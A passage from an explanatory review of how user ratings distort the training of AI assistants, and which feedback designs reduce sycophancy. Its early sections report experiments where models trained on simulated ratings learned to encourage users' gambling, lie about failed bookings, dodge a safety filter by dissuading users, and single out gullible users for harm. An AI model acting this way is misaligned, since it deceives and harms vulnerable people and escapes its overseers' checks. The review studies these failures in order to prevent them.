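| Setting | The user's situation | What tended to earn good ratings | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Wants to give in to a habit such as gambling or drinking | Encouragement | Encourage the habit and leave out its harms |
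| Booking | Wants a ticket, table or room, but the booking tool fails | No mention of the failure | Lie that the booking had worked, or put the user off making it |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful | The user trying it and enjoying it | Play down the risks |
| Politics | Asks a question that hints at an opinion | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The team started with Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta that already had safety training. In each round, the current model replied to simulated users, and a second language model rated the replies from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. The team weighted each possible rating by its probability and took the average, so an even split between 6 and 7 counted as 6.5. They treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs down, ignored the rest,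 and trained the model on these labels with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization. The updated model then produced the conversations for the next round.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. The same happened with Google's Gemma 2 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters.

In those runs, every user was "gameable", meaning that harmful tactics could win a good rating from them. The team then made only some of the therapy users gameable and gave each user a short profile, which described the gameable ones as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful habits in those users while giving everyone else suitable advice.

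Sensible ratings from the other 98% did not protect the minority, because the model could tell the two groups apart and give each the replies that group rewarded. It could do this without the word "gullible". When half the users were gameable and the groups differed only in their favourite colour, the model learned to target the right group even faster. When the two groups had identical profiles and opening messages, it had to work out the difference during the conversation and made more mistakes, behaving harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

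### What the safeguards changed

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety examples into every round of training. Even when these made up three-quarters of the data, the therapy chatbot's harmful behaviour fell only a little. Its scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity improved, however, which made the remaining harm harder to notice.

Filtering worked better. Another language model removed harmful conversations before training, which often reduced harm, although none of the four versions of the filter was clearly best. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of them instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter missed this even though its input included the failed booking and it was instructed to treat hidden errors as deception.

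In the therapy and politics settings, the filter removed most of the plainly harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behavior from the borderline ones that got through.

The standard tests were poor at detecting this harmful behavior. One checks whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests an answer, and another checks whether it praises a poem more when the user says they like it. The most harmful models often scored about the same as before training, and when 2% of users were gameable, the small differences disappeared. The sycophancy tests that OpenAI promised after April 2025 might catch an assistant that flatters everyone, but they could miss one that misleads a few people unless the tests include users like those few.

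A developer can also have a language model inspect the training conversations. Williams and colleagues found that this caught open encouragement of harmful habits but often missed the subtler steering in the booking and advice settings.

### How realistic are gameable users?

The main objection to these experiments is that the simulated users rewarded bad behaviour because the researchers designed them to. Williams and colleagues partly accept this, since their booking tool always failed and, in the advice setting, simulated users who tried something harmful had a good experience. They reply that the results still matter if even a small minority of real users would give such feedback. A few users can also give misleading feedback deliberately.

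This reply is strongest for the therapy setting, the only one where the team tested a small minority. Other parts of the set-up also made manipulation easier to learn than it would be in a real product. One conversation in eight received a thumb, always for an especially high or low rating, whereas Meta AI's users left hearts far less often. The thumbs were also the only reward in the basic runs, while Meta never used hearts as the only reward. The experiments therefore show what a model can learn under strong pressure from user feedback, but not how often deployed assistants learn it.

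Sycophancy can also increase when the ratings come from real people rather than simulated users designed to be gameable. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model on the PRISM ratings, which came from 1,500 people. One version learned from everyone's ratings together, and another also adapted to each person. Two years after the original study, 530 of the participants returned and compared these versions with the untrained model without knowing which was which. They preferred both trained versions, which were also more sycophantic, wordier and did more to build a relationship with the user. But the researchers trained on the ratings only once, and the result was much milder than a chatbot encouraging someone to gamble.

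Kirk and colleagues also had GPT-4o play each of the 530 people in the same experiment. The simulated users ranked the models in the same overall order as the real ones, but were poor at predicting each person's preferences. Compared with the real users, they were also too similar to one another, raised different topics, and were more swayed by where a reply appeared on the screen. Simulations may therefore be a reasonable guide to which model pleases people on average, but a weaker guide to how an unusual 2% of users would behave, which the therapy result depends on.

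Another experiment used simulated users who did not reward harmful behaviour. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) used a method like that of Kleine Buening and colleagues, which trains a model to reply as it would have if it had already read the user's reaction. They gave a model with 14 billion parameters 20 harmful requests, all of which it initially refused or answered safely. The simulated users accepted and praised the refusals. After repeated training on this praise, the model complied with up to 55% of a separate set of harmful requests, compared with 31% before. The 55% is close to a worst case, because it was measured at the point in training when the model was least safe.

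The users' preferences cannot explain this result, because the users had praised the refusals. Training with a fixed, irrelevant remark in place of the praise also made the model less safe, so the training method itself seems to be the cause. A model can therefore become more harmful when trained on feedback even if no user wants or rewards harm.

The choice of conversations also matters. In early trials, Abdel Sadek and colleagues saw no such effect from randomly chosen harmless prompts, but they later found particular harmless prompts that caused it. Kleine Buening and colleagues got their gains from real WildChat conversations without weakening the model's other abilities.

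### A model that learns on the job

In the experiments on manipulation, the model learned to please users in ways that harmed them. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, studied the more ordinary problem that users often thank an assistant that has failed. A small language model attempted 30 tasks a day, and each night it trained on the attempts that some judge had accepted. Kongsilp ran this process 127 times, for up to a year each.

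Most of the runs used WebShop, a simulated online shop in which the model searches for a product that fits a request and buys it. A regular exam on 50 other shopping tasks was scored from 0 to 100, and the untrained model scored about 13.

Kongsilp compared several judges. One knew the true outcome of each attempt, which a deployed assistant usually would not know. In other runs, the model judged its own work, with or without the user's comments. The third, here called a reader, was a separate model that saw the user's request and reaction but not the assistant's work. The reader never changed during a run, so the assistant could not influence how it judged.

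The runs also used two kinds of simulated shopper. The "plain" one said nothing 20% of the time and otherwise gave a fixed type of comment for each outcome. The "realistic" one might thank the assistant, complain, reply vaguely, leave without a word, or politely give up.

| Judge | Simulated shopper | Average score on day 14 | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| True outcome | Either | 62–63 | 61 after a year (one run) |
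| The model itself | Plain | 27 | Not tested |
| The model itself, with the user's comments | Plain | 16–23 | 5 after a year (separate runs) |
| First reader | Plain | 40 | Not tested |
| Second reader | Realistic | 23 | Not tested |
| Third reader | Realistic | 45 | 15 after 60 days |

When the model judged itself, it improved for about a week and then got worse. The decline did not reverse over a year, and changing how the model stored its nightly lessons did not prevent it.

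The second reader's five runs averaged 23, but two reached 55 and 57 while the other three fell almost to zero after the first night. In one failed attempt, a shopper asked for loafers and the model bought nothing. The shopper thanked it warmly for trying and left, and the reader counted this as a complete success. In each of the three failed runs, the model had trained on one to three polite endings like this.

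To prevent this, the third reader first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict on the result. On recorded reactions, it misclassified 1.0% of polite complaints and give-ups as success, compared with 15.8% for the second reader. The test favoured the new reader, because Kongsilp had built it after seeing the earlier failures and put a nearly identical example in its instructions. In training, four of its five runs scored between 53 and 60 on day 14. The fifth collapsed after learning from a single give-up on the first night.

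The four successful runs then fell to between 9 and 22 by day 60. Very few of their lessons came from failed attempts, but clear approval was rare, so the model got only about two lessons a day, compared with about 20 when attempts were judged by their true outcome. The shortage of lessons may have caused the decline, but some earlier runs with even fewer lessons kept their gains for two weeks. Kongsilp did not test a run that learned from the true outcome at about two lessons a day, which could have shown whether the shortage was the cause.

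Over the first two weeks, runs with a larger share of failures among their lessons tended to end with lower scores (a rank correlation of −0.81 across 97 runs). Part of that correlation is circular, because a model that has stopped succeeding produces only failures. The first night gives better evidence, since all the runs started at about the same level. Seven of the 20 runs with a reader learned from a failed attempt that night, and six of them ended with scores of 3 or less.

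These swings were so large partly because the model was learning a simple skill, completing a purchase. Before training, it bought a product in only 19% of exam tasks, and in most of the others it ran out of steps. When trained on the true outcome, it learned to complete 99% of purchases, but its choice of products did not improve. Training on one attempt that ended without a purchase could therefore undo most of what it had learned. A large assistant with many skills might be harder to disrupt.

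Kongsilp also used τ²-bench, a simulated customer-service test in which customers cannot check the result because the assistant changes bookings and orders in a database they never see. The third reader understood the customers' thanks correctly, but 80% of the conversations it accepted were failures that the customers had not noticed. The larger of two models, with 1.7 billion parameters, completed 23% of exam tasks at the start and 4% after 30 days.

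The customers' mistakes caused only part of that fall. When the same model learned only from true successes, its score also dropped, from 23% to 13%. About three-quarters of those successes involved airline bookings, and the model got better at these while getting worse at other tasks. Misplaced thanks had the clearest effect on the airline tasks, where the model ended at 2% when it learned from customers' reactions and 35% when it learned from true outcomes.

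### Whether a bias settles, grows or corrects itself

Williams and colleagues' models became more harmful over successive rounds, but some kinds of repeated training do not strengthen a trait. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave small models traits such as sycophancy or superstitious optimism, then trained successive versions on their predecessors' output. "Idempotent" means that repeating a step has no further effect.

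When each version only imitated the answers of the one before, most traits stayed level or faded, and the exceptions did not reproduce reliably. Sycophancy increased in one run, but the increase recurred in only five of ten repeats with different random seeds. It never recurred when the team also retrained the first sycophantic model.

Training on preferences gave a different result. In each round, the preferred replies came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original, as if users always liked the newer version better. When training continued from the latest model each time, the traits reliably grew, as the simple three-round illustration of the theory predicts. When every round restarted from the original model, the growth almost disappeared. The four traits tested this way did not include sycophancy, which the team names as a likely candidate for growth when a company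 keeps updating a model on user feedback.

The growing traits made the models' writing somewhat worse, and sentences became much shorter. But the replies usually remained coherent, so a developer who checks only for nonsense could miss the change.

Restarting may not help if a single round of training is enough to make a bias dominant. Hahm and colleagues built a model whose better replies tended to contain the word "AI". When two replies were otherwise similar, the rater, GPT-4.1, chose the one without "AI" 79% of the time. But it also preferred good replies to bad ones, so the reward model learned to favour "AI" because good replies tended to contain it. One round of training raised the share of replies containing "AI" from 19% to nearly 100%.

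Although every round restarted from the original model, the bias grew as quickly in the second and third rounds as in the first. The team saw this growth slow only by the fifth round, when the quality of replies also improved less. If an assistant's flattering replies are also its best-written ones, raters who dislike flattery could increase it in the same way.

None of these experiments lets a simulated user see how others have rated a reply, so they do not test whether herding grows during training. Language models did herd in a repeat of the Music Lab experiment, but the researchers did not train the models on the results.

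Early differences can still matter when users choose which assistant to use. In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of each model on simulated feedback, one from an audience that was 90% Democrats and the other from an audience that was 90% Republicans. The two copies then gave different answers to between 12% and 41% of new questions on which the parties disagree, depending on the model. The split was deliberately extreme and was not meant to estimate how divided real audiences are.

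The team then simulated 5,000 users choosing repeatedly among four assistants. Each assistant had a position on a left–right scale and moved towards the views of the people who chose it. The assistants started with small differences and attracted slightly different users, whose feedback pushed the assistants further apart. Their final positions correlated at 0.97 with their starting positions. This resembles cumulative advantage, although no user saw anyone else's rating.

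The assistants moved apart only when users cared enough about political fit and each assistant responded strongly enough to its own audience. Randomly reassigning the feedback among the assistants nearly eliminated the effect. In a separate training test, two copies of a small model disagreed on 32% of questions when each learned from its own audience, but only 4% when both learned from the whole population. That test ran only once for each mixture of feedback, and nobody has yet checked whether real users would notice such differences and switch assistants because of them.

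## Ways of collecting feedback and how well each has been tested

Developers can change who rates a reply, when they rate it and what question the rater answers, or they can give the ratings less weight in training. These changes address different distortions, and researchers have tested some far more than others. The largest trials took place on Airbnb and a discussion site. Trials on assistants are smaller, and many use language models in place of users.

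### Hiding votes and names

People who give feedback privately don't see other people's ratings, so hiding votes matters mainly for forums, group chats and AI judges whose prompts include vote counts. A model's name can also sway raters, so Arena hides the names during voting.

*Identity effects in social media* (Taylor, Muchnik and colleagues, 2023) measured how seeing commenters' names affected viewers' reactions on a site similar to Reddit. For 89 weeks, the experiment randomly varied whether a viewer could see who had written a comment. The data cover nearly 350,000 comments by 3,725 people and the reactions of more than 6,400 viewers.

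Commenters with a better reputation got more up-votes even when their names were hidden, presumably because they wrote better comments. A visible name strengthened this link. In the team's statistical model, reputation had a coefficient of 0.424 for hidden names, and showing the name added 0.163. So

share due to the name = 0.163 / (0.163 + 0.424) ≈ 28%

The same calculation gives 61% for down-votes. These percentages are shares of the link between reputation and votes, which is only a small part of what drives voting. The whole model accounts for about 7% of the variation in up-votes.

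Chand, Weiß and Gutzeit (2024), in *A Comment on Identity Effects in Social Media*, reran the original analysis on the same data. For votes, they report that names accounted for 26% to 60%, compared with 28% to 61% in the original. Their full range starts lower, at 15%, because it includes written replies, which the original range leaves out. The result therefore holds up, although nobody has repeated the experiment.

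Hiding names and scores from everyone removes information that readers use to find good answers. Visible popularity may have helped Music Lab's later visitors discover the better songs. A site could instead hide names and scores from only a small share of voters and rank answers partly by those voters' votes. According to MIT Sloan, Taylor and colleagues found in simulations that including votes on anonymized posts in the ranking can improve the quality of what people see. The site would also have to show those voters the answers in random order, since an answer's position can reveal its popularity even when its score is hidden.

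Airbnb tested a different kind of concealment, in which guests' and hosts' reviews of each other stayed hidden until both had written one. It used to publish each review immediately, so a host who received a bad review could retaliate, and one who received a good review could return the favour. *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-sided Reputation Systems* (Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz, 2018) found that people wrote more reviews under the new system, retaliated and reciprocated less, and gave lower ratings. In INFORMS's *New Research Highlights Motivations of Reviewers* (2021), Fradkin adds that reviews arrived sooner, which the team attributes partly to curiosity about what the other side had written.

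More candid ratings did not lead to better bookings, however, and the team found no reduction in adverse selection, the problem that buyers cannot tell bad offers from good ones in advance. The trial is only a loose guide to assistants, which do not review their users and so give them no reason to fear retaliation. Hiding votes also does not correct biases that raters share, such as a preference for answers that agree with them.

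### Asking people who did not volunteer

Feedback is distorted when users choose whether to rate, because the people who click are unusual. The most direct fix is to pick users at random and ask them. Side-by-side choices in ChatGPT come closer to this than thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings do, because OpenAI decides when to ask, but any users who ignore the question are still missing from the data.

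Airbnb has run the largest trial of asking people who had not left a review to write one. *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?* (Fradkin and Holtz, 2022) describes an experiment on about 655,000 listings that had no reviews. If a guest had not written a review about eight or nine days after leaving, Airbnb sent a reminder. For half of the listings, chosen at random, the reminder also offered a $25 coupon for a review.

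The coupon raised the review rate from 24.2% to 37% and lowered the average rating by 0.07 stars, from about 4.5. The extra reviewers differed from the others by more than that small drop suggests. The share of guests leaving five stars rose by 6.3 percentage points and the share leaving four stars by 4.6, with smaller increases for lower ratings. If the coupon did not change what the other guests wrote, the extra reviews averaged about 4.3 stars, and only half of them were five-star reviews.

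Even with the coupon, 63% of these guests wrote no review, and stays that led to a complaint to Airbnb were still less likely to get one. The extra reviews did not help later guests either. The number of nights booked did not change, and guests who later stayed at those listings used Airbnb slightly less afterwards. In an article about the experiment, also called *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?*, Fradkin explains that the paid reviews seemed to track quality less closely than voluntary ones, although they were more negative. A developer who pays users for ratings could likewise get raters who are more typical of its users but take less care.

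The other option is to correct the ratings afterwards. In the invented example of selective clicking, the honest reply got 80 thumbs up and the flattering one 120. If the developer knows how likely a pleased user is to click, dividing by that probability recovers the right totals:

honest reply: 80 / 0.01 = 8,000 pleased users

flattering reply: 120 / 0.02 = 6,000 pleased users

The probabilities of clicking are hard to estimate. A developer can estimate how clicking varies with things it records, such as the topic or the length of the conversation. But here, clicking depends on how the reply made people feel, which the developer doesn't know for people who didn't click, so it would still have to ask some of them.

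A language model can also estimate how satisfied users were when they left no rating. *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings* (Hong and Potteiger, 2026) studied 8,880 customer-support conversations at a consumer-goods firm, of which only 6% ended with a rating. GPT-4.1 read every transcript and estimated the customer's satisfaction. Conversations with a rating averaged 3.62 out of 5, while the estimate for all conversations was 2.91.

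The model's estimates had a correlation of 0.65 with customers' own ratings, but about a fifth of the estimates compared were off by two points or more. The comparison included only customers who had left a rating, so it cannot show how accurate the model is for those who hadn't. Hong and Potteiger also work for the company whose software made the estimates. Their result suggests that customers who volunteer ratings can be much happier than those who don't, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

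Neither study trained an assistant, and even a random sample would still record any preference for agreement that most users share.

### Having someone else rate the reply

When users rate replies to their own questions, the people rating a reply to a false belief are likely to hold that belief. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia call this way of collecting ratings "author-coupled" labelling. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, they conjecture that it makes reward models and assistants more sycophantic than ratings from independent people do.

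Some invented numbers show how large the effect could be. Suppose that one person in five thinks antibiotics cure colds. People who think so choose the agreeing reply over the correction 80% of the time, and everyone else chooses it 40% of the time. If the users who asked about antibiotics do the rating, agreement wins 80% of comparisons. If randomly chosen people do it, agreement wins

0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 40% = 48%

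Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward gap falls from ln(0.80/0.20), or about 1.4, to ln(0.48/0.52), or about −0.1, so changing the raters alone would reverse the direction of training.

Independent raters remove only the bias that comes from sharing the user's belief, so the gain is smaller if they also like agreement because it sounds kind. If people who know the truth about antibiotics still chose the agreeing reply 55% of the time, agreement would win 60% of independent comparisons and the gap would be 0.4.

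Bhattacharjee and colleagues came closest to testing the conjecture by comparing three datasets. These include Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers to their own questions, and Anthropic's data, where crowdworkers play the part of a user. Arena's voters favoured agreement with false moral or personal claims much more than the crowdworkers did, which supports the conjecture, but their overall preference for agreement was no stronger.

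The effect of stakes also fits the conjecture. On Arena, the more agreeable reply won more often than it lost, by 7.8 percentage points on low-stakes claims and 16.3 on high-stakes ones. In Anthropic's data, this margin fell from 12.5 points on low-stakes claims to 2.9 on high-stakes ones. People may want reassurance most when the problem is serious and their own, while someone playing a part may find it easier to prefer the warning.

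However, the datasets also differ in their prompts, their instructions to raters and the models that wrote the replies, so any of these could explain the results. A proper test would show the same pairs of replies to the people who asked the questions and to strangers, then train a separate reward model on each group's choices.

Independent raters know less than the user about what the user needed. They cannot run code on the user's computer, and they may not know whether an email suits the colleague it is for. They also have to read the conversation, which raises privacy problems more often than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down click does.

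Outsiders don't reliably notice failure either. *GAUGE* (2026) examines conversations from τ²-bench, the simulated customer-service test, where a program can check whether the assistant completed the task. Of the conversations that a panel of three human annotators judged satisfactory, 57.5% had failed. The failure rate among all the conversations was about the same, so the panel's approval was almost no help in predicting success. For each annotator individually, between 58% and 64% of the conversations they judged satisfactory had failed.

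### Asking after the advice has had consequences

A rating given right after a reply measures what the user expects to happen, and the reply can raise those expectations. A shopper who is wrongly told that a television has every feature they want will be pleased with the reply until the television arrives and some are missing. Users who are asked later can base their rating on the outcome.

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of this in which the rater sees a simulated outcome instead of waiting for a real one. In the main setting, a chatbot advises a shopper on three products. The chatbot can see every feature of the products, but the shopper has to ask about them. The shopper then buys one product or none.

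The team scored each decision by what they call true utility. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product that lacks a required feature scores −1. Otherwise,

true utility = price of the cheapest suitable product / price paid

A shopper who pays $500 when a suitable product costs $400 therefore scores 0.8.

A language model played the shopper, simulated the outcomes and chose between pairs of conversations. It chose immediately after the shopper's decision when training one version of the chatbot, and after the simulation showed whether the product met the shopper's requirement when training the other. Training on immediate ratings raised satisfaction but pushed true utility below zero. In one example, the chatbot trained this way claimed that two products had the 8K screen the shopper wanted, though neither did. The version trained with hindsight said that none of the products had one.

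The team then tried both versions on 200 people, who each talked to one of the chatbots, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and could return it. All participants rated the service again.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
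| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Immediate ratings showed no clear difference between the two chatbots, although one led people to make much worse decisions. A live trial based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings might have found them equally good.

This is the strongest evidence for any of the designs that involves both training an assistant and testing it on people, but the conditions differed from those of an ordinary product. The models were small, participants chose from a few fixed questions, all the training ratings came from a language model, and the scenario had an unusually clear outcome. On a general test of sycophancy, where lower is better, the score was 0.685 before training, 0.700 after training on immediate ratings and 0.667 after training with hindsight. Those differences are small compared with the gains in the shopping task.

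One theoretical advantage of simulated outcomes is that the chatbot cannot improve them by misleading the user. Liang and colleagues leave the conversation out of the prompt when the simulator predicts what a product will do, so false claims about the product do not affect the prediction. But if the simulator wrongly predicts that a useless supplement works, hindsight feedback will still reward the chatbot for recommending it.

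Real outcomes avoid that problem but take time, and many are hard to interpret. If an assistant wrongly recommends antibiotics for a cold, the user will usually get better anyway, because colds go away on their own, and may credit the advice. If a user doesn't apologize after a quarrel with a friend, nobody can observe what would have happened if they had. Waiting for outcomes is also hard to combine with frequent updates. Cursor can ship a new version of its coding agent within hours, while the effects of personal advice may take weeks to appear.

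Companies can much more easily measure whether users return than whether advice worked, but retention is a poor substitute. In the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, people who chose to continue with the sycophantic assistant were no more likely than the others to say the assistant they chose gave the most useful advice.

People can also return because the assistant failed and they need to try again, or stay away because a good answer solved their problem. More flattery won't always increase retention, since Conlon and Schwardmann found slightly less demand for a chatbot that was more sycophantic than usual. But retention measures the appeal of the whole product and gives little information about which reply helped.

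### Changing the question or training the rater

People may judge replies differently if a developer asks a different question. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested this with a driving game. A car loses a point for each move and gains one for each coin and 50 for reaching the goal. Raters see two short stretches of driving and choose the better one.

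Suppose the coins lie in the opposite direction from the goal. Path A spends three moves collecting three coins, for a score of 0. Path B spends three moves driving towards the goal, for a score of −3. Two people who want the same thing from the game can still prefer different paths if they judge unfinished paths differently. The first adds up the points so far and prefers A. The second compares each path with the best possible play and prefers B, because the car on path A now has a longer drive to the goal and will finish three points behind. If both choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula, the first picks A 95% of the time and the second picks B 95% of the time.

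Training a reward model requires assuming that raters judge in one of these ways. The team tested three methods of getting raters to judge in the assumed way: showing them the relevant scores, training them, and changing only the wording of the question. Showing the scores and training the raters both worked well, but showing the scores is impossible in practice because a developer who already knew them would not need ratings. Changing the question helped only in some combinations of wording and setting.

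Training does not always carry over to a new task. When the team taught people one way of judging and then asked them to apply it to a new game, one of the groups stopped following what it had learned, possibly because the task was too tiring. This design is more practical for paid raters than for users, who will not complete training before rating a response.

The comparable change for assistants would be to ask users "Which reply gives you better advice?" instead of "Which do you prefer?" This could help, since participants in Ibrahim and colleagues' study rated the sycophantic and neutral assistants almost equally for practical advice.

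Some questions work less well. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study often called a sycophantic assistant "objective", so asking which reply is more objective could still reward agreement. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey in which people most often named truthfulness as the quality they want from AI. Yet Naveed and Fain's own participants trusted the more accurate assistant less than the ordinary one, so people who value truthfulness can still fail to recognize it in a reply that contradicts them.

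People may also rate differently depending on what they think the rating is for. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments in which people who believed their answers would train an AI system changed those answers, sometimes against their own judgement, to teach it what they saw as better behaviour. Telling users that their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings shape future models might therefore make them rate more responsibly, or it might encourage campaigns to push the model in some direction. Nobody seems to have tested which is more likely.

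The wording of an AI judge's criteria can also make an assistant somewhat more sycophantic. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with an AI judge that scored its replies against written criteria. They compared criteria that emphasized values such as supportiveness and empathy with criteria that played the same values down. After 1,000 training steps, the criteria that emphasized these values had produced inappropriate agreement 2.95 percentage points more often. The team had searched for values likely to have this effect. Randomly chosen values sometimes increased sycophancy and sometimes reduced it.

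An interview gets more information than a single question. In *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models* (2025), an AI system interviewed users straight after a chat, and another component turned their answers into scores. Users' direct ratings were much more lenient and correlated only weakly with the opinions they expressed in the interview. Some of the difference could come from how the system scores answers, but users did have criticisms that their ratings did not reveal. However, few users would sit through an interview after every chat.

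### Learning from what users say is wrong

Users can point out an assistant's mistake in their next message, but the same message may also contain a personal wish, a new request or a mistake of their own.

*Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to split each user message into parts and sort them into three types. A "fix" is something that any acceptable answer to the original request would need. A "spec" is an optional refinement that suits this user or situation. "Null" covers everything that gives no reliable guidance, such as unrelated requests and contradictory comments. For example, a user might correct a fact (a fix), ask for an analogy with a kitchen (a spec) and then request a poem about something else (null).

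The distinction determines how widely the assistant applies what it learns. One add-on to the model learns the fixes, using a method like that of Kleine Buening and colleagues, and these change the model's default behaviour. A second add-on checks each finished answer and either leaves it alone or suggests a refinement. Neither add-on learns anything from the nulls.

The team trained two small models on 15,000 items of real feedback from WildChat. For one of the models, 19% of the parts were fixes, 43% were specs and 38% were nulls. A method that treats every follow-up message as a correction would therefore learn mostly from feedback that did not point to a mistake.

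| 14-billion-parameter model | Following instructions (IFEval) | General chat (AlpacaEval 2.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 65.9% | 63.8% |
| Fixes and specs both changed default behaviour | 67.6% | 64.6% |
| Fixes only | 67.3% | 64.3% |
| Full method | 69.7% | 66.4% |

Much of the improvement came from separating the two kinds of feedback. The gain on held-out questions from real users was smaller, about one percentage point, and scores on a test of knowledge and reasoning hardly changed.

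Simulated complaints made learning look easier than it is. In the team's other experiment, where a language model played the user, 97% of tasks had feedback that was relevant, specific and clear enough to act on, compared with 50% of the tasks with real feedback. Other training studies that use simulated users may overestimate the benefits of complaints for the same reason.

The reported tests do not measure sycophancy. The model itself decides whether an objection is a valid correction, so a mistaken complaint that it accepts will affect its later answers, as with Kleine Buening and colleagues' method. The developer could first check factual complaints against outside sources.

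Selection of raters also remains, because complaints come from volunteers who noticed an error.

### Limiting how much feedback counts

A developer can accept that the ratings have flaws and limit the damage in training. The simplest way is to give them a low weight. In the invented example used to explain OpenAI's April 2025 update, the primary reward scored honesty 0.2 points higher and the thumbs reward scored flattery 0.4 points higher. If w is the weight of the thumbs and 1 − w is the weight of the primary reward, then

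total advantage of flattery = 0.4w − 0.2(1 − w) = 0.6w − 0.2

Flattery gains only if w is more than a third. Below that, the primary reward keeps it in check.

This protection depends on the primary reward favouring honesty. If the primary reward is equal for the honest and flattering replies, any positive weight on the thumbs ratings will increase flattery, and a low weight only slows the increase. At a weight of 0.1, the flattering reply has an advantage of 0.04, and one training run at pressure 1 raises flattery from 30% of replies to about 31%. Ten such runs, each starting where the last ended, raise it to 39%.

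Meta's trial with hearts suggests that side effects do not always shrink in proportion to the weight. Reducing the weight from 0.3 to 0.1 left about three-fifths of the increase in goodbyes and did not make unsafe answers less common. The trial did not measure sycophancy, so it does not show what weight would be safe.

Another option is to count a heart or thumb only when a separate reward model scores the reply as helpful enough. A cheerful but useless answer would then gain nothing from being cheerful. Among good answers, users' reactions could still determine which tone is rewarded, and tone is what they are most informative about. No published trial appears to have tested this rule on user feedback. It would fail where the helpfulness score itself favours agreement, which Shapira and colleagues found in public reward models on roughly a third of the prompts tested. It would also let through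 flattering answers that are well written.

Developers can also adjust the data or the reward model. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest checking how often the agreeing reply is preferred for different kinds of claim, then rebalancing the data so that agreement is not preferred mainly where the user needs correcting. *From Constitutions to Control* reports that a preference for sycophancy can persist despite written instructions to the rater. Google's Gemma chose between replies using Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which discourages sycophancy. The rubric-based reward model fitted to Gemma's choices still gave sycophancy a positive coefficient.

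The developer can prevent such a result by requiring that coefficient to be zero or negative. Increasing the penalty also made the model's rating of a text depend less on whether the user claimed to like it. AI systems produced the labels in these experiments, so the experiments show that a developer can correct a known bias, but not how well the correction works on users' clicks. Like the agreement penalty that Shapira and colleagues derived, the correction requires a reliable way to recognize sycophancy.

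### The designs compared

The evidence is strongest for hiding votes and names, but this is least necessary when feedback is private. Most designs that address the distortions that matter more in assistants have been tested only indirectly or in small trials.

| Design | Distortion it addresses | Evidence from assistants | Evidence from other rating systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide votes and names, and randomize order | Herding | Weak: Arena hides names, but has not compared this with showing them | Strong that names sway votes (Taylor and colleagues); moderate that hiding reviews makes them more candid (Fradkin and colleagues) |
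| Ask users who did not volunteer | Selection of raters | No known trial | Moderate: a coupon brought in more critical reviews, but they seemed to track quality less well (Fradkin and Holtz) |
| Have someone else rate the reply | Raters who share the user's false belief | Weak: datasets that differ in many other ways (Bhattacharjee and colleagues) | No known trial |
| Ask after the outcome | The reply's influence on its rater | Moderate: simulated ratings for training, then a test on 200 people (Liang and colleagues) | No known trial |
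| Change the question or train the rater | Preference for agreement, and unclear judgements | Weak: indirect evidence from people, and one small model trained with an AI judge | Moderate: training raters worked in a driving game, and new wording worked in some cases (Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues) |
| Learn from explained complaints | Clicks that give no reason | Moderate for better answers (Li, Pan and colleagues); no test of sycophancy | Not applicable |
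| Give feedback a low weight | All of them, by reducing their effect | Moderate for tone and safety (Han and colleagues); no test of sycophancy | Not applicable |
| Count feedback only for helpful replies | Popular but unhelpful replies | No known trial | Not applicable |
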